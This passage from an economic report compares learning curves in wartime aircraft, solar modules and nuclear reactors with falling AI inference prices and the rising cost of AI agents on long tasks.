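The wartime build-up was faster than today's growth in AI inference capacity. A thirtyfold rise in two years is roughly 5.5-fold a year, and the Seattle plant's monthly output grew at about the same pace, from 5 planes in September 1941 to 362 in March 1944. Epoch AI estimates that inference capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year.

With the time trend removed, a tenfold rise in cumulative output cut labour hours by 39%, contract prices by 22% and unit costs by 12%. The textbook learning rate of 20% per doubling of output would give a 52% reduction. A company or government that expects a build-out to pay for itself through lower costs should probably plan on savings closer to the wartime fall in unit costs than to the fall in labour hours.

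The split between experience and time matters most for decisions to speed up production. Suppose the cost of a service falls by 20% a year while its cumulative output doubles every year, and half of that fall (in logarithms) comes from experience. If cumulative output quadruples every year instead, cost will fall by about 28% a year. It would fall by 36% if experience explained the whole decline, and by 20% if time did. The faster growth in output therefore adds only about half the extra cost reduction that a pure learning curve would predict.

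Wartime evidence fits AI least well on design, because factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, while AI developers change their product every few months. Boeing froze the B-17's design after 134 planes and then built more than 6,800 with only small changes. Many aircraft then went to separate depots that fitted their weapons, the part most likely to change, so factory labor hours left out some of the work needed to finish a plane. Token prices similarly leave out what customers spend correcting the output.

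### More output, more defects

The cost of correcting errors can outweigh a fall in price. Suppose an AI task costs $10, 5% of tasks contain an error, and each error costs $100 to fix. The full cost per task is $10 + 0.05 × $100 = $15. If the price halves to $5 but the error rate rises to 12%, the full cost rises to $17, an increase that anyone tracking only the price would miss.

Quality does not have to fall as output rises. In the car plant that NBER describes, average defect rates halved with every tenfold increase in cumulative production. That is a fall of about 19% per doubling, very close to Wright's rate for labour. But if output grows tenfold while the defect rate halves, the number of defects still rises.

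A hypothetical plant makes 1,000 cars a month with 100 defects among them, and has just enough inspectors to examine every car and catch every defect. Monthly and cumulative output then both grow tenfold, and the defect rate halves, so the plant makes 10,000 cars a month with 500 defects. If it has hired no more inspectors, they can examine only one car in ten, and if they choose cars at random they will catch about 50 defects. About 450 defects a month then reach customers, up from none, even though the average car is built with half as many defects as before. Inference capacity that grows 3.4-fold a year increases tenfold in just under two years.

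## Solar panels and nuclear reactors: why one became cheaper and the other did not

Governments promoted both solar and nuclear power for decades, but solar became cheaper while nuclear became more expensive. Solar panels cost 96% less per watt in 2012 than in 1980. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) reports that the last of the 104 reactors installed in the United States cost seven times as much per megawatt as the first.

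### The solar record

A typical photovoltaic module cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars, according to *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018). The cost fell by an average of about 9% a year before 2001 and 11% a year after. The 23% learning rate from Lafond and colleagues is close to the 20% average in a review of earlier studies. Over the 41 years of their data, cumulative production grew by about 37% a year, so it doubled roughly every 2.2 years.

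A forecaster in 2001 who extended the solar cost trend since 1980 would have predicted $1.46 per watt for 2012. Assuming yearly shocks of the usual size for solar, the error formula for time trends gives a two-in-three chance of a cost between $0.79 and $2.70. The actual cost was $1.08, well inside that range.

In 2017, Lafond and colleagues published a forecast of solar module prices up to 2025. They assumed that production would keep growing at its historical pace and predicted that the price would then fall by about 70% per decade. Most experts at the time expected solar to slow down because the sun doesn't always shine and storage was expensive.

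*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most energy-economy models underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated their cost. Underestimating growth can lead to overestimating cost. At a 23% learning rate, a modeller who expects cumulative output to grow by 15% a year will predict that cost falls to 59% of its starting level in ten years. If cumulative output instead grows by 37% a year, cost falls to about 30%. The trend-based forecasts that Baumgärtner and Farmer checked have held up better so far.

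### What made solar modules cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues started from an engineering formula for the cost of a module:

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per module × yield)

Yield is the share of output that is free of faults. Plant costs cover labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. In the model, a factory that makes ten times as many modules has plant costs about 46% lower per module.

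When several things improve at once, their savings depend on the order in which one counts them. Suppose a module contains $8 of silicon per watt, and engineers halve the silicon and double the power. Halving the silicon first saves $4, and doubling the power then saves another $2. In the other order, the extra power gets credit for $4. Kavlak and colleagues' method uses logarithms to avoid this problem, and here it would credit each change with $3. For real modules, it gives these shares of the total fall:

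| Change | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency (more power from the same sunlight) | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per unit of area | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% |
| Total fall per watt | $24.99 | $3.00 |

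Factory size became the largest single factor in the falling cost of solar panels after 2001, because factories grew from making about 13 megawatts of modules a year to 1,000 by 2012.

Kavlak and colleagues then sorted these changes by the kind of activity that caused them. They attribute 59% of the fall over the whole period to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and only 7% to learning by doing, which they define as gradual improvement through routine production. These totals mostly reflect the years before 2001, when $25 of the $28 fall took place. When the later changes are sorted the same way, research and scale each account for a little under half of the fall.

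So solar modules followed Wright's curve for decades even though practice on the factory floor contributed little. Sales still mattered, because they paid for private research and larger factories. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, account for about 60% of the fall in module costs, assuming private firms produced half the gains from research. If private research had contributed nothing, the figure would be about a third.

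Up to 23% of the fall in solar panel costs may have come from other industries. Until the mid-2000s, for example, solar firms mostly used silicon that chip makers had rejected. Nordhaus warned that this kind of outside progress would inflate learning rates.

The shares depend heavily on the model. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, compared with 8% here for the same years. Green (2019) objects in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* that the whole approach overlooks chance combinations of people and events, without which solar would probably still be expensive.

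### Reactors in four countries

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 American nuclear plants and estimated a learning rate of −115%, meaning that each doubling of cumulative capacity multiplied the cost by about 2.15. An average over many designs could hide progress within each one, so they also looked separately at the four most-built standard US designs. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. Planners often assume that costs will fall, and one international guideline for new reactors puts the decline at 6% per doubling.

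France had better conditions, with a single utility, central planning, stable rules and a few standard designs. But Grubler (2009), in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, found that the real cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first and last generations of reactors.

The size of the French increase is in dispute. In 2012 the national audit office published construction costs for all 58 reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used them to recalculate the trend and found that costs had risen by 3.76% a year, doubling about every 19 years. Grubler's estimates had shown a rise of 8.97% a year, which doubles costs about every eight years. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that reactors got cheaper as more of the same type were built, but not as the total number of reactors grew.

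In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object that the audit office arbitrarily left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. The omission makes the whole programme look cheaper, but both sides agree that costs rose, and the trend would change only if the missing costs fell unevenly on early and late reactors.

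South Korea is the main exception. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises data on 349 reactors in seven countries, and costs declined continuously only in South Korea. The country began by importing large foreign reactors, which let it skip the demonstration stage, and one company designs, builds and runs all its reactors. Koomey and colleagues urge caution because the Korean figures come from the utility and no independent body has audited them.

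China is a partial exception. Liu (2025), in *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, reports that construction costs there fell sharply in the 2000s and were stable in the 2010s. Most of the savings came with the first few units, as Chinese suppliers replaced foreign ones, and newer designs have pushed costs up again. The evidence from China and South Korea suggests that reactors don't have to get more expensive with experience, but it offers little support for a long, steady decline like that of solar modules.

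### Why experience did not help

French engineers expected bigger reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt, so they increased reactor size from 900 megawatts to 1,300 and then about 1,500. The average construction time doubled, from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last, and Grubler concludes that the added complexity more than cancelled the savings. Solar firms instead built bigger factories and kept the product small, which Koomey and colleagues consider a far more powerful kind of scale than making the product bigger.

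Builders also get few chances to learn when units are large. France's 58 reactors amount to fewer than six doublings of cumulative output, and they were split among six designs, the most common of which had 18 units. A solar factory of typical size in 2012 made over three million modules a year. Feedback on reactors was also slow. By the end of 1974 France had ordered twelve reactors and finished none of them, so planners could not apply lessons from completing the first to the twelfth.

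Standardisation probably helps, given the gains within French reactor types, but American plants with the same reactor still differed in other parts of their design and in local conditions. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings on the site, accounted for 72% of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 for one widely used reactor.

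Changing safety rules caused some of the rise in nuclear costs. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators demanded more documentation and put inspectors on site, and builders had to redo work as requirements changed. Eash-Gates and colleagues estimate that safety staff and checks interfering with construction caused roughly 30% of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 for one part of the plant, the containment building that surrounds the reactor. Regulation can't be the whole explanation, since French costs rose under much more stable rules and 40% of American cancellations came before the accident.

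Poor organisation on site was another cause. According to one set of interviews, craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked materials or tools, had too little room or were waiting for another crew. Westinghouse tried to move work into factories by using prefabricated wall sections in its AP1000 reactor. At the two American sites that adopted the design, crews still placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the rates assumed in industry guidelines. Workers had to weld and fit the sections together on site, and the sections needed extra quality checks.

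Delays also increase interest costs. Most of the figures above are "overnight" costs, which leave out financing as if the plant were built in one night. If a utility spends evenly over the construction period and borrows at 5% a year, interest adds about 14% to the cost of a plant that takes 63 months to build and about 31% to one that takes 126 months.

### Cheap technologies can spread slowly, and expensive ones fast

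France connected about 50 gigawatts of reactors to its grid between 1980 and 1990, even though each generation of reactors cost more than the last. Nuclear plants eventually supplied close to 80% of its electricity. France could do this because the state had made the programme a national priority and the utility could borrow heavily. By the end of the 1980s the utility owed some 230 billion francs. French planners had at first expected the country to use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used about 430 and ended up with more reactors than it needed. AI companies could also expand quickly while costs rose, for as long as investors were willing to pay, and they too could overestimate demand.

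Solar power, by contrast, at first became much cheaper while the industry was still small. The cost of a module fell by 86% between 1980 and 2001, but a typical factory in 2001 still produced only 13 megawatts of modules a year, about a hundredth of the capacity of one large French reactor. Steady growth from a tiny base takes a long time to produce a significant market share, but the same growth looks very fast once a technology has reached 1% of the market. If solar generation grows by 37% a year and total demand for electricity by 3%, solar goes from 1% to 10% of supply in about eight years.

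A shortage of purified silicon held solar back for a time. Around 2006 the solar industry's demand for it overtook that of chip makers, and prices surged until producers built more capacity. Deployment also depends on permits, grid connections and loans, and as solar's share grows, the grid needs more storage or backup. Cheaper modules make a project easier to finance but do not shorten the wait for a grid connection.

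### Three tests for a steep learning curve

The two histories suggest three questions to ask about a new technology:

1. Does the industry make it in small units, many thousands of times over?
2. Can engineers try a change, see the result and use it in the next units within months?
3. Is the product the same wherever the customer puts it?

Solar modules pass all three tests, and reactors mostly fail them. The tests are only a rough guide, because two technologies are a small sample and there are counterexamples, such as wind turbines, which are mass-produced but have a learning rate of only 5%.

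| | Small, repeated units | Fast design cycle | Standard product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Fairly fast | Yes |
| Data centres | Only the equipment inside | Slow for the building, faster for the equipment | Partly |
| Model software | Yes | Yes | Within one version |

Chips do well on the tests, and their learning rates are consistent with that. The data of Lafond and colleagues imply a rate of 38% for DRAM, the most common kind of computer memory, as well as the 45% for transistors. AI chip designers release a new generation every year or two, slower than a software update but much faster than a reactor.

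A data centre combines both kinds of technology. Its servers are factory products that a company can order by the thousand. The building, power supply and cooling are construction projects that depend on the site, the local grid and permits. They are simpler than a reactor and face far lighter safety rules, so their costs need not rise as reactor costs did. But they will probably get cheaper more slowly than the chips, and a late grid connection can leave even cheap chips idle.

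The model software is the part of an AI agent most like a solar module, because a developer can copy it exactly, change it within months and offer the same version to every customer. Deploying an agent is less uniform. Each company has its own files, access rules and ways of checking results, and someone has to fit the agent to them. This work is closer to building on a site than to making modules in a factory, and a falling token price does little to reduce its cost.

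## The price of running a language model of fixed ability

Tokens from different models differ so much in usefulness that researchers who track the price of AI over time hold ability constant. They record the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest price at each date of any model that reaches a chosen score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in March 2023, scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens (a blend of its input and output prices). In December 2024 Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft, scored 53% and cost $0.12. The price of matching GPT-4 on this test fell about 300-fold in 21 months.

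Three studies have measured how fast AI prices fall. Their estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because they measured different things.

### Price per token, per test and per tier

In March 2025, Epoch AI published estimates of how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen. It chose several milestones on each of six benchmarks, such as GPT-3.5's score or GPT-4's, found the models that set a new low price for reaching each milestone, and fitted an exponential trend to those prices. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year.

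The top of that range depends on very few prices. The steepest trend in the data is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and it comes from four models released within seven months in 2024. The price fell about 60-fold over those months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the yearly rate was calculated by extending that pace to a full year. Epoch AI warns that the fastest falls were recent and may not last. The slowest trends, at about ninefold a year, are for matching versions of the older GPT-3.5.

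Prices also fell in steps. The lowest price for matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell from $15 in November 2023 to $0.13 in May 2024, then barely changed for the rest of the year.

Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices, gives an example from November 2026 of how price per token can mislead. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember have the same list price for short prompts. Both score about 34 on an index of general ability at one of their higher reasoning settings, but Haiku costs about 25 cents per task and Ember about 12 cents.

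Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the price of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer at the time, which they took from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks model prices and performance. They then fitted this equation:

log(price of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + noise

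The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1−s)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain or lose. The term β₂ is the yearly change in log price for a fixed score. In their main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues kept only "frontier" models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% range | Yearly fall, all models |
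|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The paper summarises the frontier results as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price per year. The software estimate uses only 13 prices, and its range includes a price increase.

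Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. Newer models, especially those that reason at length, use more tokens per answer. If the price per token falls 40-fold while tokens per answer rise fourfold, the price of an answer falls only tenfold. Their data start in April 2024 and so exclude the early years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also include almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so any one cheap model affects their figures less.

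How fast the price falls still depends a lot on the choice of milestone. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted 60 input prices from 2020 to 2026 into three tiers by price and market position, and estimated how long the price in each tier takes to halve. The estimates do not hold ability constant.

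| Tier | Typical input price per million tokens | Half-life | Yearly fall | Share of variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% | 3% |

These rates are a poor guide to how fast the price of fixed ability falls, because a model that becomes cheap enough moves into a lower tier. In Du's own example for the middle tier, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $2 for the newer GPT-4.1 in April 2025, a fall of about 3.7-fold a year, compared with 1.6-fold for the tier. Du's figures are more useful as a record of the prices of sellers' best models, which have fallen slowly and erratically.

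The price of a benchmark run is probably the best of the three guides to deployment, because customers want finished work rather than tokens. However, it only covers answering test questions, and most of these are much shorter than the jobs people give to agents.

### Competition, hardware and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in price into three factors that multiply together. For GPQA Diamond, they start from the 5.3-fold yearly fall for all frontier models.

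They first estimate how much of this came from shrinking profit margins by looking at open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can run such a model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the work. The price of open-weight frontier models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing 5.3 by 4.6 gives 1.15, the factor they attribute to competition.

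To remove the effect of cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, or by a factor of 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves about 3.2, which they attribute to algorithmic efficiency, a broad term for every technical improvement outside the hardware.

| Factor in the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15 | 2.5 |
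| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The maths price fell more than twice as fast as the science price, entirely because of the competition factor. The algorithmic part of the fall was almost the same for both. This matters for forecasts because a seller can give up its margin only once. If margins on maths-capable models had reached zero, the total fall would have slowed from 11.7-fold to 4.7-fold a year with no change in technical progress.

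The hardware step may contain a small error. According to the title of the source that Gundlach and colleagues cite, performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, which would lower the cost of a computation by 23%, not 30%. Correcting this would raise the algorithmic factor to about 3.5. The statistical uncertainty is much larger than this correction, since the 90% range for science runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

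A more serious weakness is that the result depends on looking only at frontier models. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Cheaper hardware alone should have lowered it by more than that, so this figure implies no algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were prioritizing other things, such as speed or skills that the benchmark doesn't test. That is plausible, but it means that the threefold figure describes the best value on the market rather than the typical model.

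Algorithmic progress can lower the number of weights a model uses for each token, or the cost of using each weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parts of the network process each token. Du notes that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, which cuts the computing per token 18-fold. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation), or train it for longer than its size would normally justify. These methods make inference cheaper partly by spending more on training, and the price of a benchmark run does not fully reflect that extra spending.

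Du estimates that hardware contributed about zero to the fall in price and assigns the entire fall to an unexplained residual, which he interprets as better software and model design. The two studies agree that hardware was a minor factor. But the residual also includes changes in profit margins, and Du argues elsewhere in the paper that competition drove prices down after May 2024. His best example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was priced at $15 per million input tokens. DeepSeek entered the market with a reasoning model at $0.55, which suggests that much of the $15 was profit margin.

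### Prices in 2026

Gundlach and colleagues' price data end in November 2025, and sellers have cut prices sharply since then. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model at the time, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and left that of the top model, Sol, unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the cuts came only three weeks after launch, while cheaper Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on American sellers.

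By November, according to Willison, Luna's successor and Claude Haiku 5.5 both cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. Prices fell least for the most expensive models, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each costing 20% less than the version before. Google, by contrast, scheduled the introductory price of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December.

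OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) estimates that Luna's cost per task is about 6% of what comparable performance cost a year earlier, a 17-fold fall. This fall is faster than the range Gundlach and colleagues give, but the figure covers one model and comes from OpenAI's own announcement of lower prices.

Two indexes track what customers pay per token. One, from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, covers businesses' payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 the Ramp index had fallen 48% from its February peak of $1.22 per million tokens. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* covers more than 300 models and weights them by use. It fell 69%, from a peak of $2.07 in late May to $0.65 on 21 November, including a drop from $0.80 in the final week.

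These indexes don't hold ability constant, so they can fall even if no seller changes a price. Suppose customers buy half their tokens from a model that costs $2 per million and half from one that costs $0.20, so they pay $1.10 per million on average. If they move to 20% from the expensive model and 80% from the cheap one, the average drops to $0.56, a fall of 49%.

Some of this happened in 2026. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the share of tokens from frontier models fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, and that some firms had made cheaper models the default for their staff. In an interview for *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026), Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blames both price cuts and customers switching to cheaper models. Agents also resend the same files and instructions to the model repeatedly, and sellers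 charge much less for input they have already processed and stored. An index of average prices therefore falls as agents become more common, even if their work gets no cheaper.

The indexes show that lower prices do not necessarily bring sellers more revenue. Phillips reports that businesses on Ramp's platform used more tokens in August and September, but their total spending stayed flat.

### An implied learning rate

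None of these studies estimates a learning rate for tokens. The rates below are this report's own calculations, based on the yearly price falls and Epoch AI's estimate that the number of tokens models process grows about tenfold a year. If price falls by a factor F each year and cumulative output grows by a factor G, the learning exponent b is ln F / ln G.

For a fivefold price fall and tenfold growth, b = 1.61/2.30 = 0.70. Each doubling multiplies the price by 2^(−0.70) = 0.62, a learning rate of 38%.

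| Price measure | Yearly fall | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | 40-fold | 67% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 10-fold | 50% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 5-fold | 38% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithmic part only | 3-fold | 28% |
| Du, economy tier | 1.9-fold | 17% |

Except for Epoch AI's figure, these rates look ordinary next to those of the 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied. The lower figure from Gundlach and colleagues matches the rate for computer memory, and the rate for the algorithmic part alone is between that of solar panels (23%) and the median (34%).

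AI prices fall much faster than solar panel prices mainly because AI output grows faster. When token output grows tenfold a year, cumulative output doubles every 3.6 months, whereas cumulative solar production took about 2.2 years to double. At a learning rate of 38%, solar panel prices would have fallen by about 20% a year, while token prices would fall by 80% a year.

If the price fell fivefold each year, a firm with a fixed AI budget could buy five times as much work of the same standard as the year before. If its oversight capacity stayed the same, the share of work it could oversee would drop to a fifth of its starting level in one year. In practice, many buyers spend the savings on better models, and the cost of getting the top score on these benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year.

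The implied learning rates are sensitive to the assumed growth in cumulative output. If the price falls fivefold a year, the learning rate is 50% if cumulative output grows fivefold a year and 31% if it grows twentyfold. Tokens may also be the wrong measure of output when the price is per test. If models use more tokens per task each year, completed tasks grow more slowly than tokens, and the learning rate per doubling of tasks is higher.

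### Does use make models cheaper?

The calculation would produce a learning rate even if nobody had learned anything from running models, as in Clancy's imagined solar industry. Whether the price falls because of experience or only with time matters if growth in cumulative tokens slows, say from tenfold to threefold a year. With a 38% learning rate, the price would then fall about 2.2-fold a year, and a $100 job would cost about $22 after two years. If the price depends only on time and keeps falling fivefold a year, the same job would cost $4.

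*How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, 2026) describes savings of both kinds. OpenAI's engineers used GPT-5.6 Sol to study real customer traffic, find chips that were getting too little or too much work, and adjust the settings for each type of request. This is learning by doing, since they needed the traffic to find the problems. They also made two improvements that a laboratory with no customers could mostly have made. They had Sol rewrite the low-level code that runs on the chips, which cut serving costs by 20%. They also improved speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Hundreds of experiments on the small model made token generation over 15% more efficient.

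Sales still pay for such research, as they did for solar panels. If customers bought fewer tokens, companies would have less money to make tokens cheaper, though investors could make up the difference for a time. In the wartime data, experience accounted for very roughly half of the fall in costs. If it also accounted for half of the threefold algorithmic gain, measured in logarithms, the true learning rate for tokens would be about 15% rather than 28%. Nobody has measured this share for AI, so half is only an illustration.

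Prices also depend on margins, which can change even when costs don't. Experience can't explain why Luna became 80% cheaper so soon after launch. If cumulative tokens grow tenfold a year, they grow only about 14% in three weeks, which would lower cost by 12% even at a learning rate of 50%. The two savings with published figures, 20% from rewritten code and 15% from speculative decoding, would together cut costs by about 30% if both applied fully to Luna. OpenAI also says that spreading work better across its chips lowered costs dramatically but gives no figure, so the size of the change in margin is unknown.

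Open-weight prices are a better but imperfect proxy for cost. Roytburg describes a price war among Chinese developers, some of whom may be selling below cost to win customers. If so, part of what Gundlach and colleagues count as algorithmic progress comes from competition.

The series are also short. Gundlach and colleagues' data cover 19 months, and for GPQA Diamond their 90% range for the price fall implies a learning rate between 24% and 52%. The pace may have changed within that period. Du's productivity index, which compares prices with a rough score for quality, improved fourfold between early and late 2024 but by less than 4% over the following year.

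Researchers could use the market for open-weight models to test whether experience serving a model lowers its cost. Several companies sell access to the same model, and they can all read the same published research and buy similar chips. If experience lowers costs at a learning rate of 28%, a company that has served ten times as many tokens as a rival should have about a third of the rival's cost per token. A large company can also fill its chips more efficiently, so researchers could separate experience from scale by looking at companies that lost customers. If their costs per token stayed low after traffic fell, experience would be the likelier explanation, as it was when Ford cut production of its armoured car and labour hours per car kept falling.

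Even if costs were equal across companies, experience could still be lowering them, because engineers change jobs and publish their methods, which can quickly spread one company's experience to the rest. To detect learning across the whole industry, researchers would need a sudden change in token output that was not caused by price, such as a legal cap on agents or a long interruption in chip supply. They could then check whether costs fell more slowly afterwards. Both tests require the cost of serving a token, which AI companies rarely publish.

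## The cost of having an agent finish a long task

Although the price of a fixed benchmark score was falling, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This frontier cost, the cost of running the best available model on the hardest tasks it can do, can rise even as tokens get cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the total cost rises tenfold.

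The estimate uses only seven record-holding models for the science questions and five each for maths and software. In so small a sample, later models tend to be both better and more expensive, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from extra spending. A larger sample of good-value models gives a better idea. Their scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant. Spending mattered much less for maths and software repairs.

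Benchmark questions also stay the same length from year to year, so the rise in cost comes from getting better answers to the same questions. Agents add a further cost because people give them longer jobs.

### Why long jobs use so many tokens

An agent works in steps, such as opening a file or running a test. At each step the model typically reads the record of everything that came before, so the input grows much faster than the work does. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, half of them output, then over n steps the model reads

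2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = 1,000 × n(n − 1)

tokens of input. That is about 40 million tokens for 200 steps and 160 million for 400.

Sellers offset some of this by charging only roughly a tenth of the normal price for input they have already processed, according to Gundlach and colleagues. With that discount, the 200-step job costs about $43 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices ($8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens), and the 400-step job costs about $149, so doubling the steps multiplies the bill by about 3.5. Some sellers also charge more for long inputs. Improvado, a software vendor, notes that GPT-6 Astra's input price doubles above 272,000 tokens, a length this agent would reach after 136 steps.

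Much of the text agents produce is unnecessary. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a language model marked passages where an agent repeated known information, fetched the same thing twice or padded its text. Deleting marked passages while the agent was running removed 41–46% of its reasoning and largely preserved its results on two benchmarks. But in a separate test, deleting such text right after the first step lowered success on one benchmark from 75% to 66%. Waste varied more between tasks and agent set-ups than between models, so customers can probably cut their bills without waiting for a cheaper model.

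Spending more doesn't reliably make an agent succeed either. In the coding tasks that *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examines, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest runs to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents often viewed and edited the same files again and again. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, finds that closing the remaining gap to full completion would take disproportionately more tokens.

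Customers can also pay for several attempts and keep the best. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents optimise AI infrastructure, compares one long run with two or four shorter ones with the same total chip time. The long run did better in nine of 12 comparisons. Four short attempts did about as well as one long run on the smallest pieces of code, but worse on whole systems.

### Ord's cost per hour

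The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), asked whether agents are getting more expensive relative to the people they might replace. He started from the time horizon, a measure of ability from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than the agent's working time, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

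Ord divides one quantity by another:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's time horizon / time horizon

If the horizon triples in a year and the cost of a task at that horizon also triples, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, agents become less competitive with people on the longest tasks they can complete, even though those tasks are getting longer.

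For this, Ord used a METR chart that shows how the horizon grows with the cost per task. He couldn't use METR's total spending on each model, because METR deliberately spends more than a model needs to reach its best performance. On the chart, the line for a human engineer is nearly straight, at about $120 an hour. Each model's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. On each curve, Ord marked the point with the lowest hourly cost, which he calls the sweet spot, and a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

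At their sweet spots, xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. Near the limits of their ability, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350, almost three times as much as the engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical use of agents will fall further behind METR's trend.

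He acknowledges that the chart covers few models and that METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of o1, so the true figures may be several times lower. He did not plot hourly cost against release date, which would test his claim directly.

Dividing the budget per task by the horizon probably also overstates the hourly cost. A bigger budget lengthens the measured horizon partly because it lets the model finish tasks much longer than the horizon. If reaching a 1.5-hour horizon takes a budget large enough for four-hour tasks, dividing that budget by 1.5 gives an hourly rate 2.7 times the hourly cost of the four-hour tasks.

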